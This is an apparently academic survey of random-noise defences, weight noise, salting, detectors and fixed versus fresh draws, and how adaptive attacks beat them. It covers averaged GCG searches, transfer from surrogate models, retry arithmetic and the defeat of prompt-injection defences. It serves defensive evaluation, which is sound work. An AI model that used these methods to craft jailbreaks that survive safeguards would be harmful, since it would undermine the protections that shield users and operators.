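One of their recommendations is that if a classifier averages its probabilities over many draws, the attack should maximise the loss of the average prediction instead of the average loss. Suppose there are two labels, and three draws give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. The average loss is high, at 3.14, but the average probability is 0.6, so the classifier still answers correctly. Three probabilities of 0.4 have an average loss of only 0.92 but produce the wrong answer. The re-tests of Parametric Noise Injection and Adv-BNN averaged gradients of the loss, so an attack on the average prediction might reduce the two defences' robust accuracy further.

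### Does adversarial training explain what remains?

Däubener and Fischer cite several studies in which noisy networks remained more robust to strong attacks than networks without noise, including some where the attack used several draws of the noise. Researchers have suggested that noise smooths a network's predictions or makes its gradients more varied.

Higher robust accuracy doesn't show that the noise is responsible if the networks also differ in other ways. Rakin and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training without noise from 39.1% to 46.1% just by making each layer of their network four times as wide. A fair comparison needs the same network, trained and tuned equally well without noise.

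When researchers made that comparison using averaged attacks, adversarial training accounted for all or nearly all of the remaining robustness. The noisy ImageNet classifiers did worse than their baselines, and the best version of Adv-BNN on STL-10 did less than three points better. Neither comparison used CIFAR-10, so a small benefit there is still possible. But noise added to an ordinary model probably wouldn't provide much protection, since neither defence worked without adversarial training.

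### Chips whose weights are noisy by nature

Some experimental chips add noise to a model's weights as a side effect of how they store them. An analog in-memory computing chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of tiny devices and multiplies by passing current through them. This saves energy because the weights don't have to be moved out of memory. The conductance never exactly matches the intended value, so each chip has a fixed error in its weights. It also fluctuates with each use.

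*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier running on an IBM chip of this kind. The attacks were PGD and two that don't need gradients: Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, and one that changes a single pixel. The chip resisted all three better than the digital versions. It also labelled fewer unattacked images correctly (84.31%, compared with 88.42% for the original network), but the measure of attack success left out images the network already got wrong.

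In simulations, the researchers then adjusted different kinds of noise so that each reduced accuracy by the same amount. Noise on the output of each layer gave more protection than noise on the weights. Attack success was the same whether the noise stayed fixed or changed with each batch of images.

They also gave the attacker full access to the chip. This attacker estimated the actual weights by running 2,000 random inputs through each block of the chip, then calculated gradients from the estimates. The attack was more effective than one prepared on a software model of the chip, but less effective than the same kind of attack on digital hardware.

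These results look better for noise than the re-tests above, but the attacks were weaker in an important way, since Lammie and colleagues describe no averaging of gradients over draws. They argue that an attack made for one chip is of little use against many others, because each has its own errors. The obvious way round this is to optimise the attack over many simulated chips. They already had the software model this would need, and it reproduced the chip's behaviour well.

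The digital comparison also suggests some gradient masking. A 4-bit version of the classifier with no random noise resisted attack better than the full-precision network with the same training. Rounding produces steps in the output and makes gradients less informative, so the attack may simply have had more trouble finding adversarial images.

The text experiment used RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was too large for the chip, so the researchers simulated the noise. With noise, a gradient-based attack on the wording again succeeded less often, but accuracy on unattacked sentences fell from 86.20% to 81.96%. RoBERTa is closer to a chatbot than an image classifier is, but here it only had to choose among three labels.

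Operators may not be able to rely on this noise in future. Lammie and colleagues expect the robustness to decline as the devices improve, and *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to reduce the errors.

### Checks to copy

An evaluator of weight noise in any model can take these checks from the re-tests:

1. **Include a baseline without noise.** It should have the same design and training, with equally careful tuning. If the noise changes how the model trains, also test the trained model with its noise switched off.
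2. **Raise the number of draws per step until success stops rising.** Ten were enough to break the Bayesian networks, while the ImageNet re-test used 25. Neither number is a safe default.
3. **Restart the search from several random points.** Choose the best result on one set of draws and score it on another, so that lucky draws don't count as a better attack.
4. **Add an attack that doesn't use gradients, and average there too.** Suppose one candidate is truly better than another by 1 unit, and each measurement has a random error of 5. One measurement of each picks the better candidate 56% of the time, and 100 of each pick it 92% of the time. An attacker who holds the weights can also test both candidates on the same draws, which cancels much of the error.
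5. **Attack the answer the operator will actually return.** That may be the output of a single draw or an average over many, and the two call for different objectives.
6. **Make sure the attack can succeed when it should.** Watch for gradients that are exactly zero, allow much larger changes to the input, and attack one perturbed model whose noise is known. If the attack fails even there, its failure against secret noise says nothing about the defence.

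## Testing the defence on a language model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full adaptive attack on a language model whose operator adds noise to the weights. Anyone who builds such a defence will have to test it with an attack of this kind. The methods that broke noisy image classifiers need some changes before they can be used on language models.

### What changes from images to text

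Tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps will help. GCG therefore uses it only to pick candidate prompts, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A standard run takes 256,000 model queries to tune one short suffix, according to figures that Nasr and colleagues quote.

Judging whether an attack succeeded also takes more care with a language model than with a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. A language model can begin its answer the way the attacker wants and then refuse, drift off topic or produce gibberish, and judges often disagree about such answers. In *HarmLevelBench*, human annotators counted all of AutoDAN's attacks on Vicuna 13B as successes, while a GPT judge found full compliance in 23.2%.

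The search for an adversarial prompt usually tries to raise the probability that the model's response starts with one fixed opening. This is a proxy for a successful attack, and a poor proxy can make a model look safe. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) loosened this objective in *Guiding not Forcing*, and attack success rose from 31.5% to 85.2% on the Llama 3 8B model under attack and from 18.4% to 50.3% on average across seven other models. An evaluator who uses a poor objective could easily credit the noise for attack failures it didn't cause.

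### What averaging costs

A search with 200 steps and 500 candidates per step needs 100,000 model evaluations. Scoring every candidate on ten draws of the weight noise raises that to a million. Using one fresh draw per step keeps it at 100,000, but each step then picks the candidate that scores best on that draw, and that score is partly luck.

How much the luck matters depends on the stage of the search. Suppose the candidates' true average losses have a standard deviation of 1, and one draw adds a random error of 3 to each score. (If all candidates share the draw, any error they have in common cancels, so 3 is what remains.) Late in a search, most swaps make the prompt worse, so suppose the typical candidate is 2 worse than the current prompt. If the attacker always accepts the candidate with the best score, the prompt changes by this much per step:

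| Draws per candidate | Evaluations in 200 steps | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.04 worse |
| 3 | 300,000 | 0.48 worse |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.21 better |
| 30 | 3 million | 0.67 better |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.91 better |

With one draw per step, the search eventually goes backwards, which an evaluator could mistake for a successful defence. Early on, however, when the typical swap does no harm, one draw gives over four times as much progress per evaluation as ten, by the same calculation. It therefore makes sense to start with one draw per step and add more as progress slows.

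The attacker can also score candidates in two rounds, first testing all 500 on one draw and then the best 50 on ten fresh draws. This takes 200,000 evaluations over the whole search, a fifth of what scoring every candidate on ten draws would take. In the late-stage example, it still improves the prompt by about 0.1 per step.

### The protocol

1. Attack the original model without noise, using several search methods and some hand-written prompts. Repeat each search from different starting points and keep every prompt that works.
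2. Run these prompts on many perturbed models. Run the same requests without any adversarial text as well, because noise can weaken refusals by itself.
3. Make new prompts by optimising over a training set of draws. For comparison, tune some on the original model alone, continuing well past the first success.
4. Stop changing the prompts and test them on draws that the search never used.
5. Repeat the search with more draws and more computation, and plot success on the held-out draws against both until it levels off.
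6. Have a judge score every answer for harm and usefulness, and check a sample by hand.

The test shows little about the defence if the attack barely works without noise, because there is then almost no success for the noise to reduce. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) ran GCG for up to 24 hours at a time. The prompts it found for Llama 2 13B raised that same model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points.

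Meade and colleagues measure an attack's effect as the rate of harmful answers with adversarial text minus the rate without it. Subtracting the second rate is useful here because noise can change both. But they set negative differences to zero, which an evaluator averaging over noise draws shouldn't copy. If a prompt has no effect and chance moves the result up or down by four points equally often, setting the negatives to zero produces an apparent average effect of two points.

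One draw isn't enough to measure either rate. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, the 12 trials at the highest noise level for Llama 3 8B gave harmful-output rates from 26% to 39%. Results should also include s(x) for each prompt, because an average success rate of 50% could mean that half the prompts work on every draw or that every prompt works on half the draws.

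*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes a good way to score prompts. They sample ten answers to each prompt, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it is, with gibberish scoring zero. They call the average score the prompt's strength and use the highest to decide whether the prompt succeeded. Under weight noise, the average over draws of the noise shows how reliably a prompt works, and the highest score shows what an attacker might get by retrying. The highest score means little without the number of draws, because adding draws can raise it but never lower it.

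The judge's scores need checking, because a search will exploit any weakness in them. In one of Nasr and colleagues' searches, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but gave no evidence about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

They also give a reason to plot an attack's success against the computation it uses, instead of stopping at a fixed amount. Against one defence, their attack scored poorly at first, then improved suddenly once it found a few prompts that partly worked. An evaluator who stopped before then would have concluded that the defence worked.

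### Tuning a prompt on relatives of the target

Nobody has run this protocol on weight noise, so the evidence has to come from attacks developed on some models and tried on others. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to tune prompts on several open models at once and found that some also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Meade and colleagues repeated part of that work and got similar results on several open models and GPT-3.5, but had little success on GPT-4 and none on Llama 2 7B.

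The open models in the 2023 work included Vicuna, which learned to chat by imitating a larger model's answers. That may have made it an unusually good surrogate. Angell and colleagues tested this by training open models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. Attacks developed on the imitators then worked better on the models they had imitated.

Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open models, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. They measured how similar two models are by checking, across 10,000 harmless prompts, whether both models represent the same prompts as close neighbours. For each pair, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on the other. The predictions were never poor for highly similar pairs, and they were good for some dissimilar pairs too. An evaluator could compute this similarity for θ and θ + δ.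 If it is high, strong prompts will probably still work on θ + δ, although a prompt that only just works on θ may not.

The closest parallels to the averaged-loss attack are experiments in which the attacker tuned an input on several related models and tested it on another. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make models answer harmful requests, using more than 40 models that accept both images and text. An image tuned on one model, or on eight different ones, worked on every model it was tuned on but hardly ever on any other.

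Attacks did transfer between close relatives, models that started from identical weights and shared training data. An image tuned on one raised the others' score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model itself. Tuning an image on eight close relatives brought the score near the maximum on most of the relatives left out of the tuning, but one that had an extra stage of training still resisted. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, though each step needed eight times the computation.

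Perturbed models are presumably very similar in this sense, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't define similarity mathematically, so we can't tell from their results how much noise would make the attack fail.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why the images did so badly on less similar models. In these models, an image acts much like a direct change to the model's internal numbers, and two models can give identical answers while arranging those numbers differently. Their simplest example has two networks:

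f₁(x) = w·φ(x) and f₂(x) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)).

Here φ(x) is the internal representation of the input x, w turns it into an output, and Q is an invertible matrix. The two networks give the same output for every x, so a change to x affects both equally. But adding a vector d to the internal representation changes the first network's output by w·d and the second's by w·Qd. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions and d is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second is on average about 1% as large and equally likely to push the output in either direction.

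Weight noise probably leaves the representations in roughly the same arrangement, with Q close to the identity, so even attacks on internal representations might transfer. Text attacks are more likely to. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed higher when the models shared a language component. The earlier failures of image attacks to transfer may also be partly due to the attack method. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that do transfer, and attributes the failures to a loss that made images overfit the surrogate.

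*One Leak Away* reports a similar result for text, using eight open chat models and five specialised versions trained from each. The attack used the original model and four of the versions, and was then tested on the fifth, which it had never queried. Its average success rate was between 62.6% and 89.0%, depending on the original model, compared with 9.4% to 39.6% for GCG prompts tuned only on the original. The extra versions don't explain the whole gap, because the two attacks also search differently, but what an attacker learns from some variants of a model clearly helps against a new one.

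*HarmLevelBench* shows what happens when an attacker makes new prompts for a model whose weights have changed. The change was quantisation, which rounds the weights, and human annotators judged answers to 56 requests:

| Attack on Vicuna 13B | Original model | Same prompts on the rounded copy | New prompts made on the rounded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
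| GCG | 92.9% | 42.9% | 66.1% |

The new prompts recovered about half of the lost success for GCG and about 70–75% for the other two. This attacker had access to the exact copy it was attacking, whereas an attacker facing secret noise knows only the noise's distribution. GCG still did noticeably worse on the rounded copy, perhaps because rounding makes the gradient less useful. Gaussian noise on the weights wouldn't have that side effect.

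### Poor transfer and salting

The best evidence for the defender comes from Meade and colleagues, who tested 13 open models. GCG prompts tuned on other models almost never worked on the six that developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. Even within the Llama 2 family, prompts tuned on the 7B model didn't work on the 13B model, or vice versa.

This is weaker evidence about weight noise than it seems. The two Llama models differ in size, so they are much less alike than two perturbed copies of one model. The prompts were also weak. Meade and colleagues tuned three prompts on both Llama models together, and two of the three got no harmful answers from either model, so they had no success to transfer. The finding is still useful to an operator, because a model that resists GCG without noise is also harder to attack once noise is added, though most of that resistance would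 then come from its training.

The idea behind salting is closer to weight noise. Vörös took the name from password security, where a site mixes a different random value, the salt, into each password before storing its scrambled form, so an attacker can't use one precomputed table against every user. Many companies run copies of the same few language models, so one jailbreak can likewise work on all of them. Vörös therefore proposes altering each company's copy.

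The method first finds a refusal direction, the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. It then trains the model further, penalising it when its activations on harmful requests line up with that direction. The model still learns to refuse, but its refusals have a different internal form. This cut the success of 300 old GCG prompts from 100% to under 3%. Accuracy on MMLU stayed about the same, at 46.8% for Llama 2 7B and 49.2% for Vicuna 7B.

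The comparison with passwords has two weaknesses. A password salt is different for each user, but the penalty that Vörös describes contains no random choice, so two companies that salted the same model might end up with similar copies. Weight noise avoids this problem because every draw is different, but it shares the second weakness. Scrambling makes two salted versions of a password look unrelated, so work on one is useless against the other. Two altered copies of a language model still behave alike on nearly everything, so one prompt might work on both. An attacker could salt several copies themselves and optimise a prompt against all of them, but Vörös tested only precomputed prompts.

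### A detector that searches for noise

Some defences add noise to the embeddings instead of the weights. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) combines several noisy copies of the prompt as the model writes its answer, and calls its results an initial proof of concept. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (May 2026) claims that its defence withstands adaptive attacks.

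Its detector searches for noise that makes the model refuse, and treats the prompt as a jailbreak if it finds any within a set number of tries. The idea is that a jailbreak makes a request the model would normally refuse, so suitable noise should bring the refusal back, while no noise should make the model refuse an ordinary request.

The search changes the embeddings of the last token and some randomly chosen tokens. It first moves them towards a few anchor tokens, which were especially good at restoring refusals in earlier experiments, and then tries random noise strengths. Noise that is too strong produces gibberish, so the search narrows the range of strengths whenever that happens. About 50 tries are enough to detect 90% of jailbreaks.

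The detector cut GCG's success on Vicuna 13B from 80% to 1%. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of ordinary instructions. The strongest attack was AutoDAN-Turbo, in which a language-model agent develops its own strategies. The researchers also adapted AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR to the detector, with these success rates:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, no defence | 69% | 0% | 31% |
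| PAIR, with the detector | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PAIR, adapted to the detector | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, no defence | 75% | 31% | 60% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, with the detector | 26% | 10% | 29% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, adapted to the detector | 33% | 17% | 30% |

The detector is harder to evade than a single draw. Suppose each try has an independent 5% chance of restoring the refusal. The prompt would work on 95% of single draws, but a detector using 50 tries would catch it 92% of the time. To evade the detector more often than not, the attacker has to reduce the chance of refusal to below about 1.4% per try. Some prompts evidently do this, since the detector missed 48% of AutoDAN-Turbo's successful prompts on Qwen2.5 before anyone adapted the attack.

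The same arithmetic applies to harmless prompts. If each try had a 0.1% chance of producing a refusal, 50 tries would flag about 5% of them. The measured false alarm rate was lower, but it came from ordinary instructions. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are presumably more likely to produce a refusal. Harmless prompts are also the slowest to check, because the detector stops early only when it finds a refusal.

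The adaptive test was fairly light, because the researchers adapted only PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which both rewrite prompts in ordinary language. They didn't adapt GCG or the other token-level attack in their main comparison, and they report no attack that optimised a prompt over many samples of the noise. PAIR never succeeded on Llama 2 even without the defence, so its zero success rates on that model are not evidence of how well the detector works.

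### How Nasr and colleagues attacked other defences

Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into their attacks. In some, a language model proposed prompts, received the defended system's answers and was trained on the results to improve its attacks. In others, a language model reworded the most promising prompts over many rounds. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every task in that subset.

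None of the 12 defences adds random noise to weights or embeddings, so the results are only indirect evidence about weight noise. One defence trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Its reported attack success rate was 2%, but the adapted search raised it to 96%. Another blocks harmful answers by changing a model's internal representations, which makes it similar to salting, and the attacking model defeated it every time.

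MELON, one of the 12 defences, relies on a secret, as weight noise does. It runs the assistant a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions both times. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

These attacks need only a score for each prompt, so an evaluator can adapt them to weight noise by averaging that score over several draws of the noise. For the embedding detector, the score would be how rarely noise brings back a refusal. Neither change requires a gradient, and people can also try to improve the same score with prompts they write by hand.

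## Choosing between a fresh draw, a fixed draw and a vote

An operator who has chosen a noise distribution has to decide how often to draw from it. With a fresh draw for every request, a prompt that works on a small share of draws will eventually succeed if the attacker keeps sending it. With one fixed draw, the same prompt works every time or never. With a vote, it has to work on more than half of the draws.

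| Option | What the attacker's prompt must do | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for every request | Work on at least one of the draws it meets | Separate noise for each request in a batch |
| One secret draw for the whole deployment | Work on that draw | Almost nothing, but an unlucky draw affects everyone |
| One secret draw per user | Work on that user's draw | Separate noise for each user in a batch |
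| Vote over k fresh draws | Work on more than half of the k draws | k times the computation |

A vote on free text needs an extra step, because perturbed models rarely word an answer identically. The operator can sort the answers into refusals and compliant answers and return one from the larger group, as *SmoothLLM* does.

### Retrying the same prompt

A defence that holds on 90% of draws survives ten independent tries with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski, Tramèr, Bauer and Carlini call this effect of repeated tries the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. They assume an attacker who can query easily and without risk and needs only one success.

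Lucas and colleagues compare a random defence, which makes a new draw on each try, with a version that reuses one draw. If the random version answers an input correctly with probability p, it gets all N tries right with probability pᴺ. The fixed version gives the same answer every time, so it gets all N right with probability p, which is at least as high. They state this as a guarantee for every input, which is too strong, because the result only holds on average over draws. At p = 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the fixed draw gets the input wrong on every try, while the random version has a 35% chance of getting all ten tries right.

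They tested the argument on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the labels into votes, and calculated how often the classifier would stay right if someone kept resubmitting the same image. As the number of tries grew, the fixed version's accuracy stayed flat and the random version's fell below it, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used.

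The same calculation for weight noise gives these chances that a prompt succeeds at least once in ten tries:

| Share of draws on which the prompt works | Fresh draw | Fixed draw | Vote over 5 fresh draws | Vote over 25 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A majority vote over a few draws gives little protection against a prompt that works on 30% of draws, and it helps the attacker if the prompt works on more than 50%. For example, a prompt that works on 70% of draws succeeds 84% of the time against a vote over five draws.

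The fixed draw does well in this table partly because the attacker never changes the prompt. If an attacker tried ten different prompts, each with an independent 10% chance of working on a given draw, there would be a 65% chance that at least one worked on the fixed draw. The attacker could then reuse that prompt indefinitely and share it. If each user had a separate fixed draw, the shared prompt would work on only some accounts, but an attacker who could open 100 accounts would get 100 draws. An operator could also compute each draw from the prompt and a secret key, so that an exact repeat always gets the same noise, but adding a space to the prompt would produce a new draw.

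Prompt injection changes the comparison because the attacker may plant one text that many assistants read. If the text works on 10% of draws and each assistant has its own draw, it will succeed against about one assistant in ten. If the whole deployment shares one draw, the text has a 10% chance of succeeding against every assistant and otherwise succeeds against none. The expected number of successes is the same, so the choice depends on whether the operator worries more about a few successes or one very large incident.

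Sampling alone makes language models vulnerable to retries. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made up to 10,000 attempts per request on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added new random noise to the prompt's embeddings on each attempt. Success kept rising with the number of attempts, but some requests were far harder than others, and under stricter judging up to 43 of 400 never succeeded. Embedding noise is equivalent to weight noise in the first layer, so an operator who redraws weight noise for every query may be making similar random attempts for the attacker. The success rates probably don't carry over to the strongest current models, which Biroli did not test.

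An average success rate is misleading when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request has a 1% chance per try, about 63% succeed within 100 tries. If one request in ten has a 10% chance and the others have none, the average per try is still 1%, but no more than 10% of requests can ever succeed. An evaluator should therefore report success rates after several numbers of tries.

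### Fixed-seed versions of three defences

If a defence is robust because it is random, reusing one draw should make it much weaker. Lucas and colleagues tested this on three defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers by resetting the random seed before every prediction. They attacked the random and fixed-seed versions of each defence with PGD.

- **Randomised smoothing:** the two versions had about the same robust accuracy once each vote used at least five noisy copies.
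- **An energy-based defence:** this adds noise to the image and then adjusts it to look more like the training data. The two versions performed almost identically.
- **DiffPure:** this adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Three alternating patterns matched the fresh noise.

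They conclude that the robustness comes mostly from the voting or the clean-up step, which also work with fixed noise. DiffPure is a partial exception, because it kept only about three quarters of its robustness with one fixed noise pattern. The remaining quarter may be real protection from changing the noise, or the changing noise may just have made the gradient harder to use.

Weight noise has no clean-up step, so an operator can't expect a single known draw to stay robust in the same way. A secret draw should do better, but this study doesn't measure by how much. In the smoothing test, an attacker who knew the fixed noise did about as well as one facing unknown random noise. Lucas and colleagues leave a direct comparison of known and secret seeds to future work.

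Fixing the draw also makes a defence easier to evaluate. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices of the space around each image on a grid, which requires each image to get the same label every time. They tested k-Winners-Take-All, a defence with no randomness. Of the images that any of their methods could break, the grid search broke 95% and a single run of PGD broke 63%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap with the defence suggests that it mainly makes adversarial images harder for gradient-based attacks to find. An evaluator of weight noise could fix one draw and check whether a search without gradients finds prompts that GCG misses.

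### Attackers who see only the answers

The best case for fresh noise involves attackers who have neither the weights nor a good surrogate model. They can still build an adversarial input by changing it slightly, querying the model, and checking whether the score moved in the right direction. For a step of size μ in direction u, the estimated slope is

(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ,

where f is the score that the attacker wants to change. Suppose one step changes the true score by 0.001, and noise gives each answer a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.028, so the attacker has to repeat the pair of queries about 800 times to reduce the error to the size of the change. If a step ten times as large changes the score ten times as much, eight repeats are enough.

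Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found the same pattern when they added fresh noise to the image at every query. More attacks failed as the noise grew relative to the attacker's step. Attackers can take larger steps, but this makes the estimate of the slope coarser. They can also average repeated queries, which recovers part of what the noise took away:

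| Attack and dataset | Failure rate, one query per estimate | Failure rate, ten averaged |
|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10, ten times the query budget | 48% | 34% |
| NES, CIFAR-10, same budget | 48% | 44% |
| Square, CIFAR-10, same budget | 30% | 12% |
| NES, ImageNet, same budget | 76% | 78% |

NES estimates the slope, while Square searches at random. Averaging didn't help NES on ImageNet with the same query budget, probably because it left fewer queries for taking steps. Qin and colleagues also argue mathematically that averaging has a limited effect. But their theorem only puts an upper limit on the attacker's error, and that limit can be high even when the error is low.

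A newer defence disguises a classifier's scores without changing its labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the scores by one random positive number at each query. The Square attack always succeeded against the paper's undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Against the defended one, it succeeded 36–40% of the time when it made one query per step and 72–74% when it averaged 100 queries. The defence does little against an attacker who uses only the labels.

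Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed noise in a network's hidden layers, which is closer to weight noise. Their theory predicts that this noise also misleads attackers who see only labels, because it can flip the label of an input near the boundary. They assume that the noisy model's average output equals the original model's. If it does, an input that fools the original still fools the noisy model on average, so the noise makes adversarial inputs harder to find but doesn't remove any. An attacker who finds one on a surrogate model avoids this difficulty, and Qin and colleagues did not test such attacks.

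A fixed draw gives up this protection because repeated queries then get consistent answers. Voting weakens it, and Qin and colleagues point out that a majority answer gives the attacker a better estimate of the gradient. An operator therefore has to weigh the risk from attackers who learn from queries against the risk from those who just retry. For a chatbot that returns only text, retrying is the easier attack and requires no estimation.

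### Mixing models as a game

A simple game shows when an unpredictable choice of model helps. The operator has two models, A and B. Attack 1 breaks only A, Attack 2 breaks only B, and Attack 3 breaks both. The table gives the attacker's success rate on one try:

| Operator uses | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Model B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A or B at random, equally often | 50% | 50% | 100% |

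If only Attacks 1 and 2 exist, an attacker who knows which model is in use always succeeds, and mixing the models equally halves the success rate. An equal mix is best because if the operator used A more than half the time, Attack 1 would succeed more than half the time. Attack 3 removes the whole benefit. If it worked only 70% of the time on either model, the attacker would use it and succeed 70% of the time. The averaged-loss attack is in effect a search for Attack 3.

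Retries change the result even without Attack 3. If the defender makes a fresh choice each time, repeating Attack 1 succeeds within two tries 75% of the time and within five tries 97% of the time. If the choice is fixed and secret, the attacker can try Attack 1 and then Attack 2, and one of them is certain to succeed. So a fixed choice can be worse for the defender than a fresh one when the attacker varies the input. The Nag Factor argument doesn't cover this case.

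Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, analysed image classification as a game that penalises the attacker either for each altered image or for the size of the changes. They proved that when the classifier and the attack are both fixed, at least one side can do better by changing. The attacker alters only images close enough to the boundary to cross it. This clears one class's images from a strip beside the boundary, so the operator does better by relabelling the strip, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

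Randomness can also deter attacks when each attempt has a downside for the attacker. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a success and loses 0.6 on every attempt, successful or not. With an attack that always works, the attacker nets 0.4 per attempt. If randomness reduces the success rate to 50%, the attacker loses 0.1 per attempt on average and has no reason to try. Rate limits and account bans could therefore make fresh noise more useful than it is against someone who can retry freely.

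Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise in a follow-up, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. They proved that approximate equilibria always exist, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy.

Pinot and colleagues also built a random mixture of classifiers. It kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. They describe a classifier with injected noise as an infinite mixture of perturbed classifiers, although their method does not inject noise.

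Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this gain depended on a weak attack. The adaptive attack had maximised the average loss over the classifiers, which they proved can miss an adversarial input that exists. For example, suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, and an image lies at distance 1 from each boundary. An attacker who can move the image by 1.2 can cross either boundary by moving straight towards it, which fools the mixture half the time. The averaged-loss attack moves the image in a direction midway between the two, so the image gets only 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier.

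Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one by one. It adjusts the image to fool each one and keeps the adjustment unless the mixture's accuracy rises. They tested five network designs on CIFAR-10, using two-classifier mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. Under ARC, the mixtures were less robust than a single adversarially trained network. Evaluators of weight noise should therefore also try attacks that concentrate on a few draws, particularly if the operator allows retries.

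The linear example also shows how different the models have to be for mixing to help. If the attacker can move the image by more than √2 ≈ 1.41, a single change can cross both boundaries and Attack 3 exists. Mixing therefore helps only when the attacker's limit is between 1 and 1.41. If the two classifiers are instead noisy copies of one linear classifier, with noise 10% as long as the weight vector, their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 and the range shrinks to between 1 and 1.0025. Deep networks aren't linear, so their weaknesses may vary more between draws, but a small change in the weights is no reason to assume that they do.

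### When a fixed rule does as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) compares random and fixed classifiers. When there are only two outcomes and attempts carry no penalty, a short argument shows that some fixed rule always does at least as well as a fresh draw on a single try.

Suppose the model either complies or refuses, and let h(x) be the share of draws on which it complies with prompt x. The fixed rule complies only when h(x) is above a threshold t.

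1. For a harmful request, the attacker uses the wording with the highest h. If that value is H, a fresh draw complies with probability H.
2. The fixed rule complies whenever t is below H. If the operator picked t at random between 0 and 1, this would also happen with probability H.
3. For a harmless request, a fresh draw wrongly refuses with probability 1 − h(x). The fixed rule with a random t has the same probability of refusing.
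4. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed rules therefore make exactly as many errors as the fresh draw. At least one threshold must do as well as the average or better.

This fixed rule is a vote over all possible draws, with a threshold that need not be one half. In the game above, it could comply only when A and B both comply, which would stop Attacks 1 and 2 completely but would also refuse every harmless request that either model refuses. The argument is consistent with Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker is penalised for attempts. Some attacks succeed every time against a fixed rule, so their gain may outweigh the penalty, whereas a fresh draw can make the same attacks too unreliable to be worth making.

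No operator can run every draw, but a large fixed set may be enough. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, for classifiers that add noise to their input, a large enough fixed set of draws gives nearly the same robustness as fresh draws with high probability. The required size grows only logarithmically.

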